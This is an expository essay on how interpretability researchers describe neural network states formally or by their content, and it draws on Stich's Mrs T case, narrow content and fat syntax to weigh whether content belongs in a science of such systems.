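# Formal and intentional descriptions of what happens inside neural networks

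## Formal and intentional descriptions of a network's internal states

A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, together with a rule for combining them with an input to produce an output. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs suit the task. Engineers choose the algorithm and the data, but nobody writes down what any particular weight is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how a trained network computes its outputs.

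Researchers describe what they find inside neural networks in two ways. A formal description gives the values of internal states, the weights, and the effects that states have on one another and on the output. An intentional description gives what a state is about, for example that it represents a bridge or encodes the claim that Paris is in France. (In philosophy, "intentional" means being about something and need not involve an intention to do anything.) People disagree about when intentional descriptions apply, which raises the questions of whether they can serve as science and what researchers would lose by using only formal ones.

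### One unit, described twice

A hypothetical unit has three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if 2x₁ + x₂ − x₃ is above 1.5, and 0 otherwise. This is a complete formal description of the unit, since anyone who has the inputs can use it to work out the output.

Now suppose that x₁ comes from a sensor for light scattered by particles in the air, x₂ from a carbon monoxide sensor and x₃ from a humidity sensor, and that the output drives a siren. A natural description of the unit is that it detects smoke. A kitchen fire gives readings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, whose weighted sum is 2.1, and the siren sounds. Steam from a shower gives 0.8, 0 and 0.9, whose weighted sum is 0.7, and the siren stays off. Someone who has never seen the weights can predict from the description "detects smoke" that a burning sofa will set off the siren. The description also applies to an alarm with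 different sensors and weights, to which the formula does not apply.

Suppose somebody then saws wood under the alarm. The readings are 0.9, 0 and 0.2, the sum is 1.6, and the siren sounds. If the unit detects smoke, this is a false alarm. The formal description contains no error, since 1.6 is more than 1.5. Calling the alarm a mistake assumes that the unit is *for* detecting smoke. If it were for detecting dry airborne particles in general, it would have responded correctly to the sawdust. The intentional description also assumes that the inputs come from the sensors. If they were three numbers from a loan application, the formula would still hold exactly, but it would make no sense to say that the unit detects smoke.

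### The basic vocabulary

An activation is the number that a unit produces on a particular input. On the kitchen fire, the smoke unit's activation is 1. A layer of *d* units produces a list of *d* activations, which researchers treat as a point in a *d*-dimensional activation space. A direction in this space is a fixed set of weights, one for each unit, and the value along the direction is the weighted sum of the activations. If two units have activations 2 and 1, and a direction weights them by 0.6 and 0.8, the value is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. In symbols, the value is φᵀh(x), where φ is the direction and h(x) is the list of activations on input x.

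Researchers turned to directions because single units proved hard to interpret. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, one unit often responds strongly to several things that a person would consider unrelated. A leading hypothesis, which the survey treats as still open to doubt, is that networks encode more properties than they have dimensions, with each property on its own direction and many directions sharing the same units.

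A feature is a unit of analysis in the network, usually a direction. One example from the survey is a refusal direction, along which researchers can change a language model's activations to make it more or less likely to decline requests. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations using a few active units from a very large set. A circuit is a part of the computation that produces some behaviour, drawn as a graph of components and connections. The path from the three sensors through the smoke unit to the siren is a very small circuit.

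A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from activations, such as whether a sentence contains a negation. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not whether the network uses it. To test that, the researcher needs an intervention, which is a deliberate change to an internal state. For example, the researcher could set the smoke unit to 0 during a fire and check whether the siren stops. Setting a state to zero is one form of ablation. Patching replaces a state with its value from another occasion, and steering pushes the activations along a chosen direction.

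Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, the internal item that represents something, from the content, which is what it represents. On a street map, the printed lines are vehicles and the streets are their contents. In the alarm, the unit's activation is the vehicle and smoke is the content, if the ascription is right. A network may have several kinds of vehicle. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that in a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, directions carry some contents and distances between activations carry others. Mallory also distinguishes the contents stored in the weights from those of the activations.

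A propositional attitude is a relation, such as belief or desire, between a system and a proposition, which is a claim that can be true or false. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that believing that the house is on fire is very different from intending to bring that about, though both attitudes are toward the same proposition.

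### Two words with two senses

Interpretability researchers use "feature" both for vehicles, the internal states that represent something, and for contents, what those states represent. Iwan Williams collected examples in a blog post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* In a 2020 paper on circuits, Olah and colleagues wrote that "Features are connected by weights", which can only be true of things inside a network, but elsewhere they used the word for something a network detects in a picture. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues mostly used it for properties of the input, such as the colour red or a dog snout, but also called features directions in activation space.

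Confusing a representation's content with its vehicle hides two separate lines of research. Whether an image classifier represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things is a question about content. Researchers may find out whether one neuron or a direction across many carries the representation, which is a question about vehicles, without learning what it represents.

The word "feature" is still used in different ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) defines features as human-interpretable properties that activations encode, so features are content. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space, which is a vehicle, but they identify it by its association with a concept. Its activation must predict the concept's presence and be causally relevant to it. The word also covers several kinds of vehicle. *Causality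 is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds it applied to neurons, directions, the dictionary elements of sparse autoencoders and the nodes of circuits.

In machine learning, "representation" usually means an internal encoding of data that a model can use for some operation, according to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026). Philosophers use the word more strictly, requiring that the state play the right role in the system and that there be some account of how it can be in error.

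*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) shows two problems with the loosest sense of "represents". If a state represents whatever it carries information about, a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and a cell in the visual cortex represents an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of texture all at once. The loose sense also leaves no room for error. Suppose a brain area responds to electrical outlets exactly as it does to faces. On the loose sense, it correctly represents "face or outlet". Its response to an outlet counts as a mistake only if we add that the area's job is to help identify people. Philosophers, following Jerry Fodor, call this the disjunction problem. The same problem arises when sawdust sets off the alarm, because we need a reason to say that the alarm's state represents "smoke" rather than "smoke or sawdust".

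Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers a stricter account of representation, which starts from mutual information and adds further conditions. Mutual information is I(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the average uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Suppose a tester blows smoke at the alarm in half of all trials, and the alarm's output is right nine times in ten whether or not there is smoke. Knowing the output reduces uncertainty about the smoke from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits, so the output carries about 0.53 bits of information about the smoke. This isn't enough for representation, because mutual information is symmetrical. The smoke carries just as much information about the alarm's output, yet nobody thinks that the smoke represents the alarm.

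Yetman therefore adds that the system must be able to exploit the information, that doing so must enable robust behaviour related to the thing represented, and that the state must be part of the mechanism that produces that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink used to print it as well as the streets, but a walker uses it only to get around, so it represents only the streets. Yetman claims that these conditions together are enough for representation, but leaves open whether all of them are necessary.

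The loose sense does no harm in engineering, and Landau and Keren defend its use there. They object to arguments that start with the loose sense and end with the strict one. Some researchers found that the geometry of different models' activations becomes more similar as the models grow, and inferred that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Similar geometry is weak evidence for that inference. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can share it without being sensitive to the same property of their inputs.

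### What "formal" means without written symbols

A conventional computer program is formal in the sense that it manipulates strings of symbols by their shapes, whatever the symbols mean. Fodor applied this idea to minds in his formality condition, which says that mental processes have access only to the nonsemantic properties of mental representations. A trained network has no such strings of symbols inside it, so "formal" needs a different meaning there.

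Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, distinguishes two ideas that Fodor and others had treated as roughly the same. Formal properties, in the ordinary sense of the word, are intrinsic and physical, like the shape of an inked letter or a pattern of on-off switches. An item has syntactic properties, such as being a noun, because of its relations to other items in the system. A spoken sentence and its printed copy have the same syntax but no shape in common.

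A network's physical properties are electrical charges on a chip, which interpretability researchers seldom study. The descriptions they call formal are closer to syntax in Devitt's sense: which weights lead into a state, which lead out, and what changes when the state does. Even an activation's numerical value can matter less than its role in the network. Barez and colleagues observe that one could rotate the coordinate axes of the residual stream, the shared channel to which a transformer's components add their outputs, and preserve the computation. This would change the individual numbers but not the roles they play. The philosopher Frances Egan makes the general point that describing something as a node in a network already abstracts a good deal from the physics.

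*Meaning and Mental Representation* (Cummins, 1989) was early to identify another difference between networks and conventional programs. In a conventional program, the rules operate on the same items that carry meaning. For example, a program copies and compares the token SMOKE, which stands for smoke. In a network with distributed representations, the arithmetic operates on individual activations, while any content belongs to patterns across many of them. A full list of weights and activations is a complete formal description, but no one can read it. Because the network has no ready-made symbols, anyone who wants a shorter description has to decide which patterns to treat as units. Researchers often look for patterns that occur with a recognisable property. When they do, content has already helped to choose the items in the formal description.

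### Three questions about content

Claiming that the smoke unit represents something is different from claiming that it represents smoke, and both differ from claiming that the alarm believes there is smoke. Cummins distinguishes having any meaning at all from having a particular meaning. Ramsey (2016), in *Untangling two questions about mental representation*, criticizes theorists for either conflating the role of representing with what is represented or ignoring the role.

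Each claim needs different evidence. To test whether the unit has any content, a tester might disable it and see whether the siren stops responding to fires. If it does, that would suggest the unit was standing in for something in the room. The test does little to settle *which* content the unit has, because we would expect the siren to go silent whether that content was "smoke", "dry particles" or "danger".

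The content of a representation does not determine whether it is a belief, a desire or neither. On a familiar picture that Cummins takes from Fodor, a mind has a belief box and a desire box, and the same representation could be in either. It is a belief if the system uses it as a premise in inference, and a desire if the system treats it as a goal and stops when the goal is met. A smoke alarm has nothing like these boxes, so it may well represent smoke without believing anything. Yetman argues that representations drive some of the behaviour of language models, but stays neutral on whether they represent the world or only text, and on whether any of them are beliefs.

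None of these questions is about whether AI systems are conscious. Yetman's standard examples of representation, such as the subconscious cognitive map and the parse tree, are things people can have without being aware of them. Mental vocabulary makes this easy to forget. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) quotes researchers who apply "thought", "metacognition" and "deception" to a model's activations while saying they don't mean to imply consciousness, and it criticises a well-known paper for dropping the scare quotes around "reasoning" in its title. Researchers can consistently use such words while disclaiming consciousness, but the disclaimer doesn't define what the words mean.

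### The dispute in its simplest form

Describing a network's internal states in terms of what they represent makes them intelligible. Yetman borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which a squirrel reaches a bird feeder from many starting points and past many obstacles. The explanation that the squirrel represents the feeder and the space around it covers every case, whereas a purely physical account would have to be different each time. For a network with billions of weights, an intentional description may be the only one short enough for a person to follow.

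Whether an intentional description applies may depend on who is describing the network. Baker and colleagues point out that whether a state holds information in usable form depends on who is supposed to use it, much as an encrypted file represents its text only for those who have the key. What counts as relevant also depends on the task, which people can describe differently. If sawdust sets off an alarm, a caretaker who wants warning of fires will call it an error, while a safety inspector who worries about what carpenters breathe will call it a success, even though the unit and its weights are the same.

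The content of a human belief is not much easier to specify. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of believing that one left something at home, where it is unclear whether the content of the belief is that the thing is on the bed or in the bedroom. Known drives such as hunger help an observer narrow down the beliefs behind an animal's action, but there is no agreed list of drives for language models.

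Stephen Stich concluded that because content is vague, a science of the mind should do without it and keep to syntax. Aydede, in *Syntax, content and functionalism*, replies that Stich's syntactic theory is just as vague and observer-relative. If that is right, someone who describes a network formally still has to decide which of its patterns count as the same state.

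## Mrs T and Stich's case against content in science

Stich's case for doing without content starts from a woman he calls Mrs T, who worked for his family when he was a child. He describes her in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, a chapter of *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (Stich, 1983). As a young woman she followed politics closely, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. In her sixties she still told the story and explained how it had affected the politics of the time. In her seventies her memory began to fail, although her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. At first she had trouble remembering recent things, such as where she had left her knitting. Later she could not say how the Senate differed from the House, what a president does, or who George Washington was.

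A few weeks before her death, Mrs T was asked what had happened to McKinley, and she answered that he was assassinated. She did not know whether he was alive or dead. She could not say what an assassination is, whether assassinated people die, what dying is, or whether she had died herself. When asked about McKinley again, she was still quite sure that he was assassinated.

Almost everyone Stich asked said that Mrs T no longer believed McKinley was assassinated. They thought that nobody can believe a man was assassinated without some idea of what an assassination is and some grasp of the difference between life and death. But she certainly believed it in 1901, and it is much harder to say when she stopped. Forgetting how long a president's term lasts surely didn't end the belief, and neither did forgetting George Washington. In the book's next chapter, *A Content Theory of Belief*, Stich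 concludes that there was no such moment, and that her belief became less and less the belief that McKinley was assassinated. Similarly, one could arrange pieces of furniture from obvious couches to things that are hardly couches, and find no natural place to separate the two.

### The theory that Mrs T makes trouble for

Real brain diseases are messier, but for simplicity Stich supposes that the illness erased Mrs T's memories one by one and left the rest of her mind intact.

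On one theory of belief, the brain stores sentence-like items, and to have a belief is to have one of these items in the right place. Two items count as the same belief if they *would* interact in the same way with stimuli, other mental states and behaviour, even if their actual effects have differed. Stich calls this a narrow causal account. For example, Stich's belief that all men are mortal once led him to conclude that Socrates was mortal. Otto also believes that all men are mortal, but he has never heard of Socrates and so has never drawn that conclusion. His belief still counts as the same as Stich's, because it would lead him to that conclusion if he came to believe that Socrates was a man.

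By this standard, Mrs T's stored sentence has kept all its causal powers. If a doctor could restore her other memories, it would combine with "assassinated people die" to produce "McKinley died", as it once did. The narrow causal account therefore implies that she believed at the end of her life exactly what she had believed in 1901, which conflicts with common sense. Stich infers that when we decide what somebody believes, we consider the other beliefs the person actually has as well as the causal powers of the state in question.

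Common sense can also treat two beliefs as the same when the narrow causal account treats them as different. Suppose a friend tells two men, one of them blind, that a cat is next door. If both trust the friend, we would normally say that they now share a belief. Yet a glimpse of the cat's tail could produce this belief only in the sighted man, so the two states have quite different causal powers.

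### Comparing other people's states with our own

On Stich's alternative analysis, someone who says "Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury" is partly acting, because they utter the words "lead floats on mercury" without asserting them. They then claim that Andrea is in a state similar to the one that would typically lead them to say those words in earnest. Every ascription of belief therefore compares the believer's state with a state of the speaker's.

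Stich thinks people compare states mainly in three respects. One is causal-pattern similarity, which is how alike the states are in what they would do. On the narrow causal account, it is the only respect that matters. To show its effect, Stich imagines nine men called Dave. Their stored sentences stay the same, but their powers of inference suddenly break down, more severely in each man than in the one before. The first Dave can no longer chain conditionals. The eighth still affirms that if it's raining he should take his umbrella, but when he learns that it is raining, he no longer concludes that he should take it. Stich is strongly inclined to say that this man has lost the belief.

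Ideological similarity is likeness in the surrounding beliefs. Mrs T had lost it, and a young child who announces that E = mc² lacks it too. Stich remarks that the belief behind his eight-year-old son's use of those words might one day become a physicist's belief without much change in its own causal powers. The boy would mainly need to acquire many other related beliefs.

Two people's beliefs are similar in reference to the extent that the words they would use to express them refer to the same things. Tom, a contemporary American with no interest in history, remembers only that someone called Ike was a politician and a military man, played a lot of golf, and tended to muddle his words. Dick, a young man in Victorian England, remembers the same facts about a different Ike, whom Stich invented. The two sets of stored sentences match exactly, but most people still say that Tom and Dick believe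 different things, because Tom's belief is about Dwight Eisenhower and Dick's is not. They say so more firmly if the Victorian Ike never played golf, since Dick's belief that Ike played golf is then false and Tom's is true.

How much weight each respect gets depends on the context. Stich shows this with a thought experiment in which Mrs T sees her husband wired to a chair, apparently receiving painful shocks. The experimenters tell her that the red button will stop the shocks if McKinley was assassinated, and that the green one will if he wasn't. She rushes to the red button. Almost anyone would explain this by saying that she believes McKinley was assassinated. Her mind is in the same state as it was during the interview, but the interview drew attention to everything she had forgotten, while the buttons draw attention to an inference she can still make.

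The case of Peter, who is colour-blind and doesn't know it, is similar. When Peter examines a bright green Christmas ball and puts it in the box for red ones, a colleague protests that Peter can't really believe it is red, and we tend to agree. Later Peter takes a job at a chemical plant, where he is told to pull the red lever if an alarm sounds. When one does, papers are hiding the red lever, so he pulls a green one and causes a disaster. Here it seems natural to say that he pulled it because he believed it was red.

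Philosophers sometimes asked Stich what the content of Mrs T's final belief was. He replied that the question makes no sense until somebody defines "content". In his view, ascribing content to a belief is just a way of describing it, and our ordinary practice doesn't require content to be an extra thing that the belief has.

### Vagueness, context and unfamiliar minds

Similarity comes in degrees, which is why there was no moment when Mrs T stopped believing. Similarity also depends on what we are interested in. Stich asks whether the USSR was more like Canada or more like Cuba. The obvious answer is Canada in a conversation about climate and Cuba in one about political systems. On Stich's analysis, whether Peter believed that the green thing in front of him was red likewise has no answer independent of the conversation.

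Some belief ascriptions can still be precise. A gallery visitor who calls two portraits similar is speaking loosely, and the remark would still be true if one of the sitters had no earrings. An expert comparing a painting with a forgery under a microscope can use "similar" much more strictly, and would not use it if the forger had left out the earrings. Context can set a precise standard for what someone believes in the same way. This is a difficulty for a science because the standard depends on the occasion, and a general law has to hold across many occasions.

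We ascribe beliefs by comparing other minds' states with our own, so ascription works worst for minds unlike ours. Stich imagines future scientists who sincerely assert that "Hydrogen atoms are single-petaled superheterodyning negentropy flowers". The state behind this remark may play a large role in their thinking, but we have no comparable belief and no sentence of our own that reports it. These scientists may also say, as we do, that the Hindenburg exploded because it was full of hydrogen. Stich found that most people without training in philosophy answer "yes and no" when asked whether the scientists and we believe the same thing about the Hindenburg.

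A language model trained only on text is hard to classify for the same reason. It may have absorbed far more about McKinley than Mrs T knew, and it can draw many of the usual conclusions from his assassination. But it has never seen a living or dead person, and its links with perception differ from ours even more than those of the blind man with the cat. If Stich is right, whether its states count as the belief that McKinley was assassinated depends on which of these facts matter to the person asking.

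The evidence for these claims is what people say about imaginary cases, and some of it has not held up well. Hewson, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, tested the everyday concept of belief empirically and found that it favours a narrow account, contrary to Stich's claim. Hewson took the result to undermine Stich's reason for keeping the concept out of cognitive science. Stich has also come to distrust his own method. In *Replies to Critics*, his contribution to a volume of essays on his work, he admits that he had relied on his own intuitions and those of a few colleagues and graduate students, and he cites a growing body of research in which people outside that group often have different intuitions. The button test depends less on how most people would judge the case, because it needs only that the same person's judgement of Mrs T can change when her state has not.

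### From loose ascriptions to formal types

Stich's argument that science should classify mental states formally can be set out in steps.

1. To say that someone believes that *p* is to say that they are in a state similar to the one we would express by saying "*p*".
2. The context settles which respects of similarity count and how much similarity is enough, and the speaker's own mind is the standard of comparison.
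3. So whether two states count as the same belief depends on who is asking and why. There is often no sharp boundary, and there may be no clear answer at all for minds very different from ours.
4. A science that explains behaviour needs generalisations that hold across subjects and occasions. It therefore has to sort mental states in a way that doesn't shift with the context or the observer.
5. So it should not sort them by their everyday content.
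6. It can sort them instead by their causal relations to one another, to stimuli and to behaviour, and describe these relations by means of formal objects.
7. So it should type mental states formally.

The stories about Mrs T, Peter and the Daves support the first three steps. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, and Stich later lost confidence in it. His conclusion was only that serious scientific psychology should not use the notion of belief. In a later paper he says that everyday talk of beliefs has important uses, and that his official thesis doesn't imply that beliefs don't exist.

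The syntactic theory of mind is Stich's account of what psychologists should do instead. Stich quotes the original 1983 statement of it in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (2011), a reprint of a paper from the early 1990s. The theorist first specifies a class of formulas, built from basic symbols by fixed rules, and then supposes that every subject has internal states that correspond to these formulas. The correspondence can differ between brains, so quite different neural states may correspond to the same formula in two people. Finally, the theorist states psychological laws in terms of the formulas. One such law might be that a person with belief-like states corresponding to "if A then B" and "A" will normally acquire one corresponding to "B". The law applies whatever A and B are about, and a psychologist could use it without supposing that they are about anything.

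A theory of this kind would account for Mrs T rather well. In its terms, she would still have one formula in her store but would have lost nearly all the formulas that used to interact with it. A psychologist could then predict that she would repeat her sentence about McKinley, fail to say whether he was dead, and press the red button. No prediction would depend on whether she *really* believed that he was assassinated, which would be a question about how we like to describe her.

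### Duplicates in different environments

Stich first published a separate argument against content in 1978. It does not depend on vagueness, and would apply even if everyone agreed precisely on what everyone else believed.

The argument uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose that on another planet, Twin Earth, the clear liquid in the rivers is a chemical called XYZ instead of H₂O, though people there call it "water". An Earthling and her exact physical duplicate on Twin Earth both say "Water is wet". Most philosophers judge that the Earthling's belief is about H₂O and her duplicate's is about XYZ, so one could be true and the other false. Because their heads are the same, the difference cannot lie there. Externalism is the view that the contents of some mental states depend partly on the thinker's surroundings or history. Philosophers call such content wide,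 or broad. Narrow content, if there is such a thing, is content that exact duplicates must share.

Stich noticed that stories about Twin Earth "drive psychologists up the wall", so in his 1983 book he used an example about vegetables instead. He had heard that the British call endive what Americans call chicory, and vice versa. In his example, John, an American, and Robin, an Englishman, know almost nothing about salad, and each declines some, saying "chicory is bitter". Many of Stich's American informants hesitated over how to describe Robin's belief in English, but nearly all of them agreed that to report it in Chinese, they would use the Chinese word for what Americans call endive.

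Stich's 1978 argument combines such judgements with what he calls the principle of psychological autonomy, which says that the states and properties psychology uses to explain behaviour must depend only on the organism's current internal physical state. Exact duplicates would therefore share all of them. *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis* applies the principle to knowledge. Whether a person knows something or merely believes it may depend on facts outside them, and Stich holds that what knowledge adds to belief makes no difference to psychology. He says the same about what distinguishes remembering something from seeming to remember it. If everyday content isn't fixed by a person's internal state, the principle rules it out of psychological explanations too.

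Critics attacked both premises. Tyler Burge and Patricia Kitcher were among those who denied that psychology must restrict itself to what duplicates share. Whether it should depends largely on what we want to explain. To explain the output of the smoke unit in the previous section, we need only its formula and its three inputs, wherever they come from. But to explain why a building with such an alarm tends to empty when there is a fire, we must include the link between the unit and smoke, which the formula alone doesn't give us.

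Exact duplicates of people exist only in thought experiments, but developers can duplicate a neural network exactly by loading the same weights on another machine. Suppose one copy of a driving network controls a real lorry while another runs in a simulator and receives the same inputs. An activation that tracks the distance to a real pedestrian in the first copy tracks only a number in a computer program in the second. Anyone who wants interpretability to list what a system believes, as the philosopher David Chalmers does, has to decide how to treat this difference.

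A researcher can respond to this problem in at least three ways. The first is to report only what the two copies have in common and say nothing about real pedestrians. The second is to treat the environment and the training history as part of the evidence, so that interpreting a network involves studying more than its insides. The third is to stipulate a normal environment, such as the roads on which the developer means the network to drive, and interpret every copy relative to that. This takes little work, and people seem to assume a normal environment tacitly for most of the labels they attach to features, but a label may then be wrong for a copy running somewhere else.

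### Narrow content and fat syntax

Jerry Fodor wanted to keep content in psychology but accepted that everyday wide content was unsuitable, so he proposed constructing narrow content from it. As Stich explains the proposal, the narrow content of a thought is a function in the mathematical sense, which takes a context and returns a wide content. For the thought behind "Water is wet", the function returns a content about H₂O when the context is Earth and one about XYZ when it is Twin Earth. The duplicates' thoughts have the same function, so they share a narrow content even though their wide contents differ.

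Some critics complained that nobody can say what a narrow content is. It can't be that water is wet, since the duplicate on Twin Earth doesn't think that. Stich, who might have been expected to agree, defended Fodor by suggesting square brackets around a sentence, so that "believes that [water is wet]" applies to everyone who believes that water is wet and to all their exact duplicates. Oddly, this can give one person two seemingly conflicting beliefs. Suppose Sam lives in the south of a country, where pots are made of aluminium, and his duplicate lives in the north, where pots are made of molybdenum but people call it "aluminium". Each of them believes both that [pots are typically made of aluminium] and that [pots are typically made of molybdenum]. Stich doesn't think this matters, because the brackets are designed to widen the original categories, so it is no surprise that some overlap.

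Stich objected instead that narrow content is too coarse to be useful. If a trusted friend told Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, that there was a fat cat in the room, she would believe it, and so would Stich if a friend told him. Their states have the same wide content and therefore the same narrow content. But countless sights and sounds would produce the belief in him and not in her. If a psychology puts the two states in one category, its laws cannot describe how each one arises.

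Stich's later version of the syntactic theory therefore distinguishes two ways of deciding whether states in different people share a syntactic type. Skinny syntax requires only that the states interact with other internal states in the same pattern. Fat syntax also requires the same pattern of interaction with stimuli and behaviour. Stich says he had always meant the fat kind, but admits his earlier writing was not always clear about it.

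| Way of sorting states | Exact duplicates on Earth and Twin Earth | Keller and a sighted, hearing person, both told of the cat |
|---|---|---|
| Wide content | Can differ | Same |
| Narrow content | Same | Same |
| Skinny syntax | Same | Same, if they reason alike |
| Fat syntax | Same | Different |

Fat syntax is still a formal classification. It includes a state's links with inputs and outputs, but it identifies the inputs by their effects at the system's surface and doesn't need to refer to anything outside the system. A description of a network is fat in this sense if it traces a state back to its inputs and forward to its outputs without labelling any of them.

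### Generalisations that a formal theory might miss

Defenders of content reply that a formal psychology would leave out regularities that everybody relies on. The best-known example is from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's *Computation and Cognition* (1984). A pedestrian sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials a 9 and then a 1. Any American can predict that the next digit will be another 1. The pedestrian might instead have heard the crash or learned of it from a passer-by, and might dial with any finger. In each case, the prediction depends on what the pedestrian believes has happened, wants to do about it, and knows about emergency numbers. A description of only the physical stimuli and movements would not show what these cases have in common.

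This objection is strong against describing people purely in terms of physics, but Stich never proposed that. A syntactic type can cover many different physical states, as long as they play the same causal role. The objection has more force against fat syntax. A blind witness and a sighted witness who both dial for help have states with different links to stimuli, so their states fall under different types and the theorist needs a separate law for each witness, whereas a theory that uses content needs only one. Skinny syntax would group the two witnesses together if their inferences matched, but Stich would then lose the fine distinctions he counted in favour of his theory.

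Describing mental states by their content also loses some generalisations. "People who believe that someone was assassinated believe that he is dead" is among the safest of these generalisations, but it doesn't help with Mrs T. Either she is an exception to it, or she doesn't believe that someone was assassinated and we can't use that belief to explain why she pressed the red button. The formal theory covers both the interview and the button press with the same description of her state. A science of the mind, or of neural networks, would probably use both kinds of generalisation, with each more useful for some subjects than for others.

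Language is a harder problem for Stich, because we usually describe what people say by its meaning. Crane (1990), in *The Language of Thought*, argues that a theory of mind has to explain this behaviour and that a purely syntactic theory cannot. Stich had suggested only that cognitive psychology might not need to explain linguistic behaviour described in this way, and Crane objects that Stich doesn't say how else to describe it. A language model's output has an obvious alternative description, as a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a formal theory can aim to explain those probabilities. That would completely explain the output as the engineers define it. But a user who asks why the model gave the wrong date for McKinley's death is asking about the output described by its meaning.

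### Vague terms in sciences that work

In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), Stich retreated from his case against content, saying it was still unsettled whether a successful science could use intentional categories. He didn't explain what had changed his mind, and Frances Egan later pressed him on this. She agreed that everyday ascriptions of content are vague and depend on context and observer, but denied that this makes them useless to science. She argued that researchers need content to connect the mathematical core of a computational theory with the abilities it is supposed to explain.

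In his reply to Egan, Stich concedes that serious psychology has not all turned into computational theories with no need for beliefs and desires, as he assumed in 1983 that it gradually would. He also sees no reason to expect that it will. Psychologists who study heuristics and biases have made surprising discoveries about how people form beliefs. Those who study how children come to understand other minds, and why autistic children have difficulty with it, write constantly about beliefs and desires. Stich accepts that this work is science and that it is flourishing.

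This casts doubt on the fourth step of the argument, because it suggests that a science can make progress with categories that shift with the context. Stich finds this puzzling and doesn't claim to know how psychologists do it. The gallery example suggests one possible answer, which is that an experiment supplies a context. If a child watches someone hide a toy and the experimenter asks where a puppet will look for it, everyone knows which similarities between the child's state and an adult's matter. The ascription can then be precise enough to test, though the same words might have to meet a different standard in another laboratory. On this view, the vagueness would do the most harm when researchers apply a result from one setting to another.

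Daniel Dennett takes a more relaxed view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997, revised 2025), he regards everyday ascriptions of belief as irredeemably indeterminate and treats them as a quick way of predicting what a system will do. Someone who shares this view can keep ascribing beliefs to Mrs T, or to a chess program, as long as it helps, without expecting to find a distinct inner state for each belief. They will look to a mature cognitive science for the causes of behaviour.

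Perhaps researchers who speak of representations are not using the everyday notion. Stich takes this idea from Robert Cummins, who held that computational theories use a notion of content quite different from that of common sense. Egan says that in theories of vision, what a state represents depends on which properties of the outside world it tracks. A scientist modelling Mrs T's visual system would therefore have ascribed the same contents to its states before and after she forgot what death is. If a feature in a neural network represents something in this sense, the objection from surrounding beliefs doesn't apply to it. Stich's argument would still apply to anyone who also said that the network *believes* something.

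A survey of researchers gives some idea of whether their notion is any sharper. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023), Luis Favela and Edouard Machery questioned an international group of 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers. Participants read scenarios in which a brain responds to a stimulus and judged several descriptions of the response. One description used the word "representation", while five used other expressions, such as saying that the brain activity is "about" the stimulus or "carries information". Answers differed little between disciplines. Participants seemed uncertain which kinds of brain activity involve representations, and they preferred causal descriptions that didn't mention representation at all.

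These results fit Stich's view better than they fit the hope that scientists have tacitly agreed on a technical meaning. Differences in jargon between the fields can't easily explain an uncertainty that all the fields share. But a short scenario leaves out much of what a researcher would know about a real experiment, and if Stich is right about context, we should expect people to hesitate when that information is missing. A preference for causal descriptions also doesn't show that the participants thought the other descriptions were false. Favela and Machery consider two remedies, reforming the concept of representation and eliminating it. The stricter definitions that Yetman and others have proposed are attempts at reform. Elimination would bring neuroscience close to what Stich recommended for psychology in 1983.

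### Whether syntax can do without semantics

Crane challenges the proposal by asking how anyone could identify the syntax of a mind without using content. A brain state has many physical properties, such as its temperature and chemical make-up, and most of them have nothing to do with syntax. Fodor can pick out the syntactic properties as the ones that make a state with a certain content lead to the appropriate inferences and intentional actions. Stich can't use this method because he wants to do without content.

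Crane thinks that leaves Stich with two bad options. The first is to use content as a guide and then discard it. Suppose that Alf eats an egg because he believes that eggs are wholesome and that this is an egg, and wants to eat wholesome things. Stich would replace the beliefs and the desire with states that correspond to formulas, and would treat the matching English sentences as an aid to the reader. Crane replies that we can ignore the meaning of Alf's states, but that ignoring it doesn't show it isn't there. Fodor himself agreed that one can give a complete causal account without mentioning content. The second option is to identify the syntax without using content at all. Crane argues that the claim that the mind has syntax then becomes empty.

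The argument is strongest where researchers have to find the units themselves, as they do in a trained network. If they choose the units by looking for patterns that correlate with bridges or board positions, they are using content as a guide, as Crane predicts. They could also look for parts that interact strongly with one another and weakly with everything else. It would matter little whether these parts deserved to be called syntax, as long as they helped to predict what the network does.

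Another difficulty supports Aydede's charge that Stich's theory is as vague as the one it replaces. Stich says that states in two people share a fat syntactic type if their patterns of causal interaction are "pretty much the same", which is itself a judgement of similarity. The nine Daves, whose inferences fail one after another, are as much a problem for this theory as for belief, since there is no obvious point at which a stored sentence stops being "pretty much" the same syntactic item. Within a single network a researcher can avoid the problem by giving the exact numbers, but it returns when the researcher claims to have found the same circuit in two networks, or in one network before and after further training. The formal theorist still has an advantage, because anyone can state how much difference they will tolerate and measure it without consulting their own beliefs. But somebody has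 to choose that threshold, and the weights don't determine it.

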